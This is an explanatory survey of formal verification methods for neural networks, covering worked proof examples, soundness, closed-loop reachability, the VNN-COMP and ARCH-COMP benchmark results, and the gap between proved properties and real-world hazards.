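# Validating formal safety methods for machine learning in real-world settings

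## What a formal safety proof says about a learned system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Unlike a test, which tries the system on one case, a proof covers every case in a stated set, including those nobody thought to try. Computer scientists have worked on formal verification since the late 1960s, at first with pen-and-paper proofs of tiny programs and later with tools that automate most of the work. The aviation industry now uses such tools on flight software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes one called Astrée, which checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

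A training procedure adjusts a neural network's numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Unlike handwritten code, the resulting network contains no steps that a reviewer could read and approve. But it is still a definite mathematical function, so mathematicians can prove things about it. It is harder to determine whether a proof about that function establishes much about the car or aircraft that uses it.

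### The network, the property and the three answers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (pixel values, speeds, distances) and returns another list (a score for each possible label, say, or a steering angle). *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) explains that each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. Each unit that performs these steps is called a neuron. The most common nonlinear function is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

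A property, or specification, consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A proof must show that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its network receives five measurements of the drone and an approaching aircraft and picks one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, receives this property as a range for each of the five measurements and a constraint on the output.

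According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the property researchers have studied most is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign is locally robust there if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most a fixed small number ε. "Small" refers to the change in pixel values, and a sticker on the sign or fog can change those values by far more than ε.

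The verifier works backwards, hunting for an input in the set that breaks the condition. It can return three answers. "Proved" means that no such input exists. "Broken" comes with a counterexample, an actual input that violates the property. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its calculation was too rough to decide. (Many tools print UNSAT for "proved" and SAT for "broken", because the question they put to the solver is whether a violation exists. UNSAT is the good news.)

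### A proof small enough to do by hand

Here is a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

Suppose x1 is the speed of a car and x2 is the closeness of an obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is the brake command, from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). The input set contains every pair with x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The condition is that y is at least 0.1, which means the car always brakes at least a little.

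The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Neither range goes below zero, so the max changes nothing, and h1 and h2 have these same ranges. Subtracting the largest h2 from the smallest h1 gives a lower bound on y of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is correct but falls short of the required 0.1. The calculation hasn't found an input that breaks the property either, so the result is "unknown".

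Now cut the range of x1 at 0.5 and repeat the sums on each half.

| Range of x1 | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Bounds on y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 to 0.6 (uncut) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

On both halves y is at least 0.1, and the halves together make up the whole input set. That is a proof.

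The uncut attempt failed because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. It combined the smallest h1, which occurs at a speed of 0.4, with the largest h2, which occurs at 0.6, but no car travels at both speeds at once. Cutting helps because, as *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the overestimate shrinks as the input range narrows. In this network the error exactly equals the width of the x1 range, so it is 0.2 for the whole range and 0.1 for each half. Cutting the range into twenty slices would prove that y is at least 0.19.

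It is also true that y is at least 0.2, but no number of slices would prove it, and algebra does. Neither max changes its input in this region, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, and x2 is never below 0.1. Modern verifiers do this sort of algebra by carrying linear expressions in the inputs through the network instead of ranges alone.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes ReluVal, a verifier that combines algebra and cutting in a loop. ReluVal computes bounds on the output and stops if they show whether the property holds. Otherwise, it tries a few random inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it cuts the input ranges into narrower ones and starts again, reporting a timeout if it reaches a preset number of rounds. Had the condition been "y is at least 0.3", the random inputs would soon have found a violation and ended the search,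 because a quarter of the input set violates that condition. For example, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.1 give y = 0.2.

Falsification means searching for failures without attempting a proof, and engineers usually do it in simulation. Any failure they find is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Interval arithmetic without cutting is sound but incomplete, as the braking example showed. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states that when such a method fails to find a proof, "we do not know whether a correctness property holds or not."

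One way to make verification complete is to encode the whole network as exact constraints, add the negation of the property, and use a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the property holds. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The leading tools therefore start with fast, rough bounds and split the problem only where necessary, a strategy called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two ways to split the problem. One is to divide the input set, as above. The other is to take a neuron whose ReLU could be on or off within that set and treat the two cases separately.

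The three answers differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, describes how the annual competition for these tools uses this check. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that works. There is no such quick check on "proved", so if every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error goes unnoticed.

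*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests whether verifiers report false proofs. It uses 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs and correct ones almost everywhere else, so that an ordinary search for counterexamples would miss the planted ones. A verifier that reported "proved" on such a case had to be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition. A claim that a verifier is sound therefore usually describes its algorithm, and the program that implements the algorithm can still have bugs.

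### Open loop and closed loop

The braking proof is an open-loop result, meaning that it covers only the network. The network's braking command is at least 0.1 whenever its inputs are within the stated ranges. Whether the car stops in time depends on the car's mass, its tyres and the road, and on what the network does a moment later, when speed and closeness have changed and may be outside those ranges.

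A closed-loop analysis takes in the network together with the machine it controls, over time. Akinwande and colleagues write the machine's state (position, speed and so on) as x and advance it in steps of length δ:

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε) × δ

Here F(x) describes how the machine moves by itself, u(x) is the network's command, B describes how commands act on the machine, and ε is a disturbance, such as wind, that may take any value in a stated set. The system counts as safe if, from every permitted starting state, it reaches a goal region within the time allowed and never enters a forbidden region. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every state the system can reach.

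Overestimates do more damage here because each step starts from the inflated result of the one before. For example, a machine might have a single state x, between −1 and 1, that does not move by itself, and a controller that always commands u = −x. With δ = 0.5 and no disturbance, the true state halves at every step. Plain interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero, so the method cannot show how well the controller works. Closed-loop verifiers have to preserve the link between state and command from one step to the next, which is much of why they are hard to build.

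A definition that uses discrete time steps also covers only the instants at those steps. If the steps are a tenth of a second apart, a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres between them, and the proof does not cover that motion unless it includes an argument about the time in between.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Validation vs. Verification*, verification answers the question "Did we build the system correctly?" and validation answers "Did we build the right system?" In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification likewise shows that a product complies with its requirements, and validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

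For both agencies, verification can include tests and inspections. Researchers in formal methods use the word more narrowly, as this section does, to mean proving that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Validation means gathering evidence that the property and the model fit the real system and its real hazards. Successful verification produces a theorem, whereas the evidence from validation may be strong or weak, and later experience can overturn it.

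### What a proof takes for granted

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the verification task as E, M ⊨ P: in environment E, the model M satisfies the property P. For learned systems, Wing adds D, the data on which the system has to work. A verifier establishes that the relation holds, but people have to supply E, P and D, and the proof is only as useful as those descriptions. The small braking network illustrates four ways a correct proof can fail to guarantee safety in practice.

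The property may not capture the hazard. Here the hazard is hitting the obstacle, but the property was only "brake at least a little". Throughout the region, y = 2 × x2, so braking does not depend on speed, and the network brakes no harder at a speed of 0.6 than at 0.4. The proof is correct, but a driver who read it as a guarantee of safe stopping would be badly misled.

The running program may not compute the function that the verifier examined. Verifiers usually check a converted copy of the network, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, list ways the copy can differ from the original, including mismatched preprocessing and a different convention for padding the edges of an image. Rounding can also change what the program computes. The proof above relied on 0.5 − 0.4 being equal to 0.1, but in the standard 64-bit arithmetic of most computers the result is very slightly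 below 0.1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this kind of rounding makes every leading verifier they know of unsound once a network is in use.

A system may encounter conditions that the proof's model does not cover. A closed-loop proof that assumes dry asphalt does not apply on ice. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work (place, weather, speed, traffic and so on) its operational design domain, and a proof is relevant in service only where its model covers that domain. An assumption breach is a moment in operation when one of the proof's assumptions is false. A breach need not cause an accident, but the proof offers no protection while the breach lasts. This is one reason to use runtime assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a trusted fallback.

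The sensors may deliver incorrect inputs. If dirt on a lens turns a true closeness of 0.8 into a reading of 0.2, the network receives a pair inside the proved set and brakes at 0.4, as the theorem allows. Cameras pose a harder problem because nobody has a precise mathematical description of the images they will capture on the road. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the common substitute is a small region around each training image. A new photograph of a real street may lie outside all of these regions.

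These worries are older than machine learning. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle, because a program runs on a physical machine and theorems about an abstract program cannot guarantee what the machine will do. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, questions this argument. Fetzer had a point about the machine, but the theorem is still useful, because engineers can use a good proof to see what they still need to check. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs in computing, the project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these remaining assumptions, including the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the model predicts. It says that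 assumptions about the physical world need validation "by other means".

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found evidence that failures do gather in those places. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* examined three conventional programs that coordinate data across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. It reported 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the thin layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a request always arrives in one piece. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, despite more than eight months of work that included a deliberate search. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the bugs found in them came from assumptions that the proofs relied on.

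The seL4 team can write down its assumptions as a short list of specific items, but the environment and inputs of a neural network that processes street scenes are hard to specify this way. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) includes modelling the environment and writing the specification among its five main challenges for the field.

### Five stages of evidence

NASA's handbook allows validation in every phase of development, on models as well as finished hardware. What validation can reveal depends on where it takes place.

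| Stage | What happens there | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | A verifier runs on stored networks and stored properties | Whether the tool can decide the question, and how fast |
| Simulation | The network controls a simulated machine in a simulated world | Bad outcomes that the property failed to rule out, so far as the simulator is faithful |
| Controlled site | A real machine runs on a closed track, a test range or in a laboratory | Errors in the running program, the sensors and the model of the machine, under conditions the staff chose |
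| Supervised operation | The system works in its real setting while a person stands ready to take over | Assumption breaches that nobody staged, and how often they come |
| Routine service | The system does its ordinary job without that special supervision | Rare events, wear, and changes in the surroundings over months or years |

A later stage of testing does not always give stronger evidence. Ten laps of an empty track may reveal less than a million well-chosen simulated encounters, and a watchful safety driver can prevent failures that would have shown an assumption to be false. When a project mixes stages, the stage that counts is the one where the verified component ran. If a company verifies a braking network and tests it only in a simulator, the evidence for that network is at the simulation stage, even if the company has many cars on the road running other software.

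## What the benchmarks contain and why they stay small

Most published proofs about neural networks come from the benchmark stage, and two annual competitions supply much of the material. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, covers open-loop properties. ARCH-COMP, part of a workshop on verifying physical systems, has a category for closed-loop problems.

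### How to read a VNN-COMP result

The competition's basic unit is the instance: one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with a hundred photographs. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so a proposer who wants many instances has to give each one less time. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances at 116 seconds each, for a total of just under six hours.

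Kaulen and colleagues describe the scoring for 2025, when seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, whether "proved" or "broken", and loses 150 for a wrong one. "Unknown" and a timeout both score zero, and there is no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool teams vote for it. Otherwise it goes into an extended track with its own ranking. In 2025, 16 benchmarks were in the regular track and nine in the extended track.

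The table shows the range of sizes. Parameters are the weights and constants that training adjusts. The last column gives the answers from the 2026 competition of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in both 2025 and 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Track in 2025 | Proved / broken / all instances, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | Extended | 68 / 12 / 80 |
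| safeNLP (sorting sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | Regular | 418 / 662 / 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | Regular | 139 / 47 / 186 |
| ViT (image classification) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Extended | 123 / 0 / 200 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects seen by a robot) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Regular | 93 / 6 / 100 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Extended | 0 / 36 / 45 |
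| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Regular | 127 / 33 / 200 |
| VGG-16 (image classification) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Extended | 18 / 0 / 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solves every instance for the largest network in the table, VGG-16, but fails on 77 of 200 instances for a transformer with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 instances, and some of them allow just one pixel of the image to change.

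*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the field's current results. Thirteen tools competed on 30 benchmarks, 24 of which the teams voted into the regular track. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94 per cent). Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. It decided 3,108 instances and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT came third with 1,814 points.

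An instance counts as solved whether the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample, and 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 answers were counterexamples. The two safeNLP networks classify sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The leading tools solved every instance in that benchmark, and 61 per cent of its properties were false, so a network can fail most of its checks and still be reported as "100 per cent solved". The share of false properties doesn't measure a network's quality either, because many proposers deliberately include them to catch tools that would wrongly prove them.

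Scores can also mislead, because they don't show what share of the instances a verifier solved. On one benchmark, α,β-CROWN earned 590 points for 59 correct answers and lost 150 for one wrong one, leaving 440. Vibecheck earned 530 points for 53 correct answers and gave no wrong ones. Vibecheck therefore received a score of 100 and α,β-CROWN 83, although α,β-CROWN had decided more instances. Penalizing wrong answers heavily is sensible, since a false proof is much worse than no answer.

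Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a basic tool, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds once without splitting, and gives up if neither step produces an answer. It solved 46 per cent of the regular instances. It also solved 149 out of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so a high score on that benchmark doesn't show that a verifier is advanced.

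### Twelve closed-loop problems

Closed-loop networks are smaller still. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same 12 problems as in 2025 and the four tools that attempted them. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

One problem is an adaptive cruise controller, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Two cars are driving safely when the one in front suddenly slows down. The gap between them has to stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres in total at the starting speed. The network issues a new command every tenth of a second, and the proof covers five seconds of driving, or 50 commands. All four tools proved that the gap stays large enough, in times from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

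The starting conditions for that proof are narrow. The rear car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, the front car's is between 32 and 32.2, and the gap is at least 79 metres. The front car always receives the same braking command. The proof does not cover a rear car that starts at 25 metres per second or a front car that brakes harder.

Some of the other results hold for an even smaller set than the organisers specified. In the quadrotor problem, a drone has to climb to a given height, starting from positions and velocities that may each vary by 0.4 either way. The tool JuliaReach could not prove this, but succeeded when the six starting values varied by only 0.004, which gives a set with a trillionth of the original volume. Another tool, CORA, proved the original property in 33 seconds. For the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA's table of results shows a tick with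 an asterisk, because the proof covers starting ranges only 40 per cent as wide as the specified ones.

Simplifying the environment can reverse a verification result. VerticalCAS is a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may follow the advice with more or less acceleration. The specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, the organisers allowed simplified versions in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the most dangerous one. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety in the first version and found a violation in the second.

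Timing matters in the same way. The specified controllers update at fixed intervals, but the tool immrax treats them as continuous. On the single-pendulum problem, the other three tools proved that the property holds, while immrax showed that the continuous version violates it. These results are compatible because the two versions are different systems, even though they share a benchmark name.

Nobody has solved the spacecraft-docking problem as specified. Its controller is simple, with two layers of 256 neurons, but the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. In an attempt with CORA, the simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large to be useful.

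### Why the cost grows so fast

Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are a large family whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, but the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one of VNN-COMP's benchmarks from logic puzzles, in which the task is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so that output reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

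The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle, so a second output rules them out. This output is the sum of x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all variables x, and each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier's task is to prove that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is zero. The counterexamples are exactly the puzzle's solutions, so a proof shows that the puzzle has none. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

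This result concerns the worst case. Manino's benchmark has 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026. In practice, the difficulty comes from splitting, the step that made the braking proof succeed. If a verifier cuts every input range into ten slices, a network with five inputs needs 10^5 boxes, which takes under two minutes at a thousandth of a second per box. A network that reads a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs and would need 10^3072 boxes, more than any computer could ever check.

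For images, verifiers split on neurons instead. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of "on" and "off". But when the input set is tiny, most neurons stay on or stay off for every input in it, and the verifier can treat them as linear functions. This is why a network with 138 million parameters can be manageable, and why so many benchmarks cover only very small changes to one image.

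Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. For example, the first neuron of the braking network in the previous section received z = x1 + x2, which lay between 0.5 and 0.9, so it was always on and its output was z. That output can be replaced with 0.7 + max(0, z − 0.7) − max(0, 0.7 − z), which still equals z but uses two neurons that may each be on or off. In 2026 the two leading tools solved all 120 instances of the Relusplitter benchmark, while SuperSimple solved 52.

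Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes adds work at every time step of a closed-loop proof, because the verifier has to follow each box through the whole run. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so error accumulates over 500 steps in ten seconds of balancing. Training a controller differently can make it faster to verify. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, the organisers supply one ordinary controller and one trained on whole sets of states at a time. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the other in 2.3 seconds.

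### What the property language could not express

A verifier can check only properties that can be written in a language it accepts. VNN-COMP uses VNN-LIB, whose first version handled little beyond input ranges and simple output constraints. Ladner and colleagues list what it lacked, including support for properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. Monotonicity is an everyday example, since stating it requires comparing two runs. If one measurement gets worse and nothing else changes, the estimated risk should not fall.

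Benchmark proposers worked around the language's limits by changing the networks. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and the property relates the steering command to the aircraft's position. Version 1.0 of the language could not relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output. In another, a network predicts how to run a power grid. Checking the physical constraints required sines and cosines, which the language lacked, so the proposers built the equations into the network as extra layers.

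Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB specification language on the field's mailing list, vnn-list, in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, allows nonlinear operations and can refer to more than one network. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came with a 2.0 version, although tools fell back on the old version when they did not support something in the new one. Four of the six extended benchmarks exist only in 2.0 because the old version could not express them. One of these tests the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks, and the leading tools found counterexamples in all 50 of its instances.

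ARCH-COMP's organisers still write the specifications in plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format would make it easier for new tools to join.

### Fitting the network to the tools

Some proposers also replaced the system they cared about with one that verifiers could handle. For example, a learned database index uses a small network to guess where a record is stored. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in this benchmark in 2026, but those proofs do not apply to the original design.

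The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers and three attention heads, because the proposers cut both numbers sharply to make verification feasible. These transformers classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The object-detection benchmark is named after YOLO, a well-known family of detectors, but its proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one that takes images 52 pixels square. The drone benchmark has a 275-parameter controller, and its proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them, so the proof does not cover any error in that approximation.

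MetaRoom is an example of how small a property can be. It tests whether a robot's camera still recognises an object after moving slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark represents this movement as a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. These limits allow many images that no camera movement could produce, so the property is harder to prove than robustness to the movement itself.

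Filtering instances by difficulty changes what the percentages mean. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every image that a basic method could already prove, and kept some with known counterexamples. As expected, SuperSimple proved none of the 200 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent of this selection, which does not measure how often a verifier would succeed on a new photograph.

### Who chooses, and what stays out

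Tool teams largely choose the benchmarks their own tools will run on. They vote on which ones enter the regular track, and many also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular ones in 2026. This is no sign of foul play, and the team made its own task harder by filtering out whatever its basic method could prove. But the arrangement favours problems that several existing tools can at least load and attempt, because a network that none of them can read would win few votes.

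The organisers publish every network in an open repository, so a carmaker could not enter its braking network without making it public. Collins Aerospace is the only company among the proposers that Ladner and colleagues name for the regular track. It contributed three networks with at most 262,000 parameters for predicting how long an aircraft part will last. Secrecy probably keeps some industrial networks out, but it is hard to know how many because there is no record of networks that were never submitted.

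The doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) criticises the wider literature on similar grounds. Researchers often test a new verifier on a few benchmarks made for that purpose and compare it with rivals chosen for no clear reason, so several methods have been presented as the best without being compared with each other. König sees VNN-COMP as an improvement but objects to its rankings, because a total score suggests that one tool is better in every case and hides whether a lower-ranked tool solves instances that the winner cannot.

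König's study ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, with 100 images for each classifier. The main analysis allowed each pixel to change by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The experiments took roughly one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. The study left every tool on its default settings, as a newcomer would, whereas competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance.

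The verifiers often solved different instances. On 2,500 instances with handwritten digits and ReLU networks, at least one of the five CPU verifiers solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42. On another 2,500 with small colour photographs, at least one solved 972, but no instance was solved by all five. The three GPU verifiers did better and overlapped more. At least one solved 2,308 of the digit instances, and all three solved 948. An engineer whose verifier returns "unknown" therefore has good reason to try another, even a lower-ranked one, before concluding that the tools can't settle the property.

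### False proofs that a ranking can miss

Most benchmarks don't include known correct answers, so a false proof can go unnoticed. SoundnessBench partly addresses this with deliberately planted counterexamples, and VNN-COMP now includes a version of it. In 2025 every property in that version was false, so a tool could have done well by never reporting "proved". The 2026 version has 60 instances and mixes true and false properties. α,β-CROWN made its only penalized mistake on this benchmark, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, made eight.

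The competition counts both false proofs and faulty counterexamples as wrong answers, so a tool's total doesn't show how many of its proofs were false. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and nnenum, an older tool, had 58. Five of the 13 tools had none.

A result on the ViT benchmark shows why known answers matter. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved and received the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But on the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT solved 49 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 160. The scores can't show whether ACT has an unusually good method for transformers or a bug, because the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark "may not be able to reflect soundness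 issues in verifiers".

A better remedy would be for each tool to write out its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, a buyer who receives a "proved" result from one verifier has good reason to ask for confirmation from a second tool with different code.

### What the suites are for

The organisers set out to compare tools, not to certify products. Ladner and colleagues give the aim as an objective comparison of methods "in terms of scalability and speed", and Sasaki and colleagues describe theirs as a friendly competition that surveys what tools can do without ranking them. Comparison needs problems that several tools can finish, because a benchmark that no tool can solve doesn't reveal differences between them. The problems also need to stay the same so that progress is visible. The ACAS Xu properties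 originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 within the two-minute limit. On an unchanged ARCH-COMP problem, JuliaReach cut the time for one proof from 232 seconds to 66 in a year.

This defence is sound for the tools but weaker for the claims that people attach to the results, some of which the organisers have encouraged. On the VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, they invite proposers to submit "important real-world problems" and mention AI safety and reliability. A good ranking is evidence that a verifier is strong and mostly free of bugs, but the competition does not test whether the property and the network resemble anything in real use.

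### How far the tools now reach

Verifiers can now handle some larger networks. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, and three other tools proved at least 15. α,β-CROWN also decided 20 of 21 instances on image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters. Those networks have only five inputs, which set the distance of a car in the picture and some features of the scene, so a verifier can split the inputs directly.

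Proving broader robustness claims still takes a lot of computation. Kaulen's benchmark of "challenging certified training" uses image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with 1,000 seconds per image, and 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs timed out. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and for 66.0 per cent the verifier could also prove that changing each pixel by up to two steps out of 255 would not change the label. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proved share fell to 60.3 per cent and the timeouts more than doubled, to 14.3 per cent. When Kaulen allowed changes of eight steps, accuracy fell to about 57 per cent and the proved share to about 35 per cent. An engineer who wants a provable network therefore gives up some accuracy, and more as the permitted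 change grows.

The competition set contains 60 of these images and over-represents hard ones by design. Images that had timed out make up 30 per cent of the set. The best tool solved 63 per cent of the set, with an average time limit of six minutes per image.

Some teams have weakened the guarantee to handle larger problems. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a method based on conformal prediction, which scales better to large networks and many inputs. In outline, the program runs the network on random inputs from the set, measures how widely the outputs scatter, and draws a region large enough to contain the output for a new random input with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent. The result can be useful evidence, but some inputs in the set may still break the property. The stated probability also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the program's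 samples, which isn't true of inputs chosen by an attacker or altered by the weather.

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches widely for the network's most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the organisers accepted 204 of them. On the image-generating networks, SobolBox reported nine properties as proved, one more than either of the two leading tools, but also gave two wrong answers. An accepted "proved" earns 10 points whichever method produced it. Anyone relying on a "proved" answer therefore needs to find out whether the tool covered every input or only sampled them.

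## Checking that the property matches the hazard

Engineers start from a hazard, such as two aircraft colliding, and have to turn it into a property, which states that the network's output meets a condition Y for every input in a set X. A proof of that property rules out the hazard only if X contains every input the network will receive in service (coverage) and outputs that meet Y are enough to prevent the hazard (sufficiency). The verifier does not check coverage or sufficiency.

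Engineers describe a system's working conditions, its operational design domain, in words. X is a set of numbers, and it should include every input that the sensors can deliver under those conditions. X is easiest to define for a system like ACAS Xu, whose networks read distances, angles and speeds. Pagetti (2023) defines the ACAS Xu domain as a range for each input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the ranges from the networks' training data: up to 60,760 feet between the aircraft, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone, 0 to 1,200 feet per second for the other aircraft, and any angle.

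Even these ranges leave out whether the other aircraft will turn, how noisy the sensors are, and how quickly the drone follows the advice. A proof about collisions has to model those conditions or assume them away.

### Deriving a property from a hazard

Genin, Papusha and colleagues show how to derive a sufficient property for a simplified game in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. One of them, the intruder, tries to hit the other, which can accelerate slightly harder.

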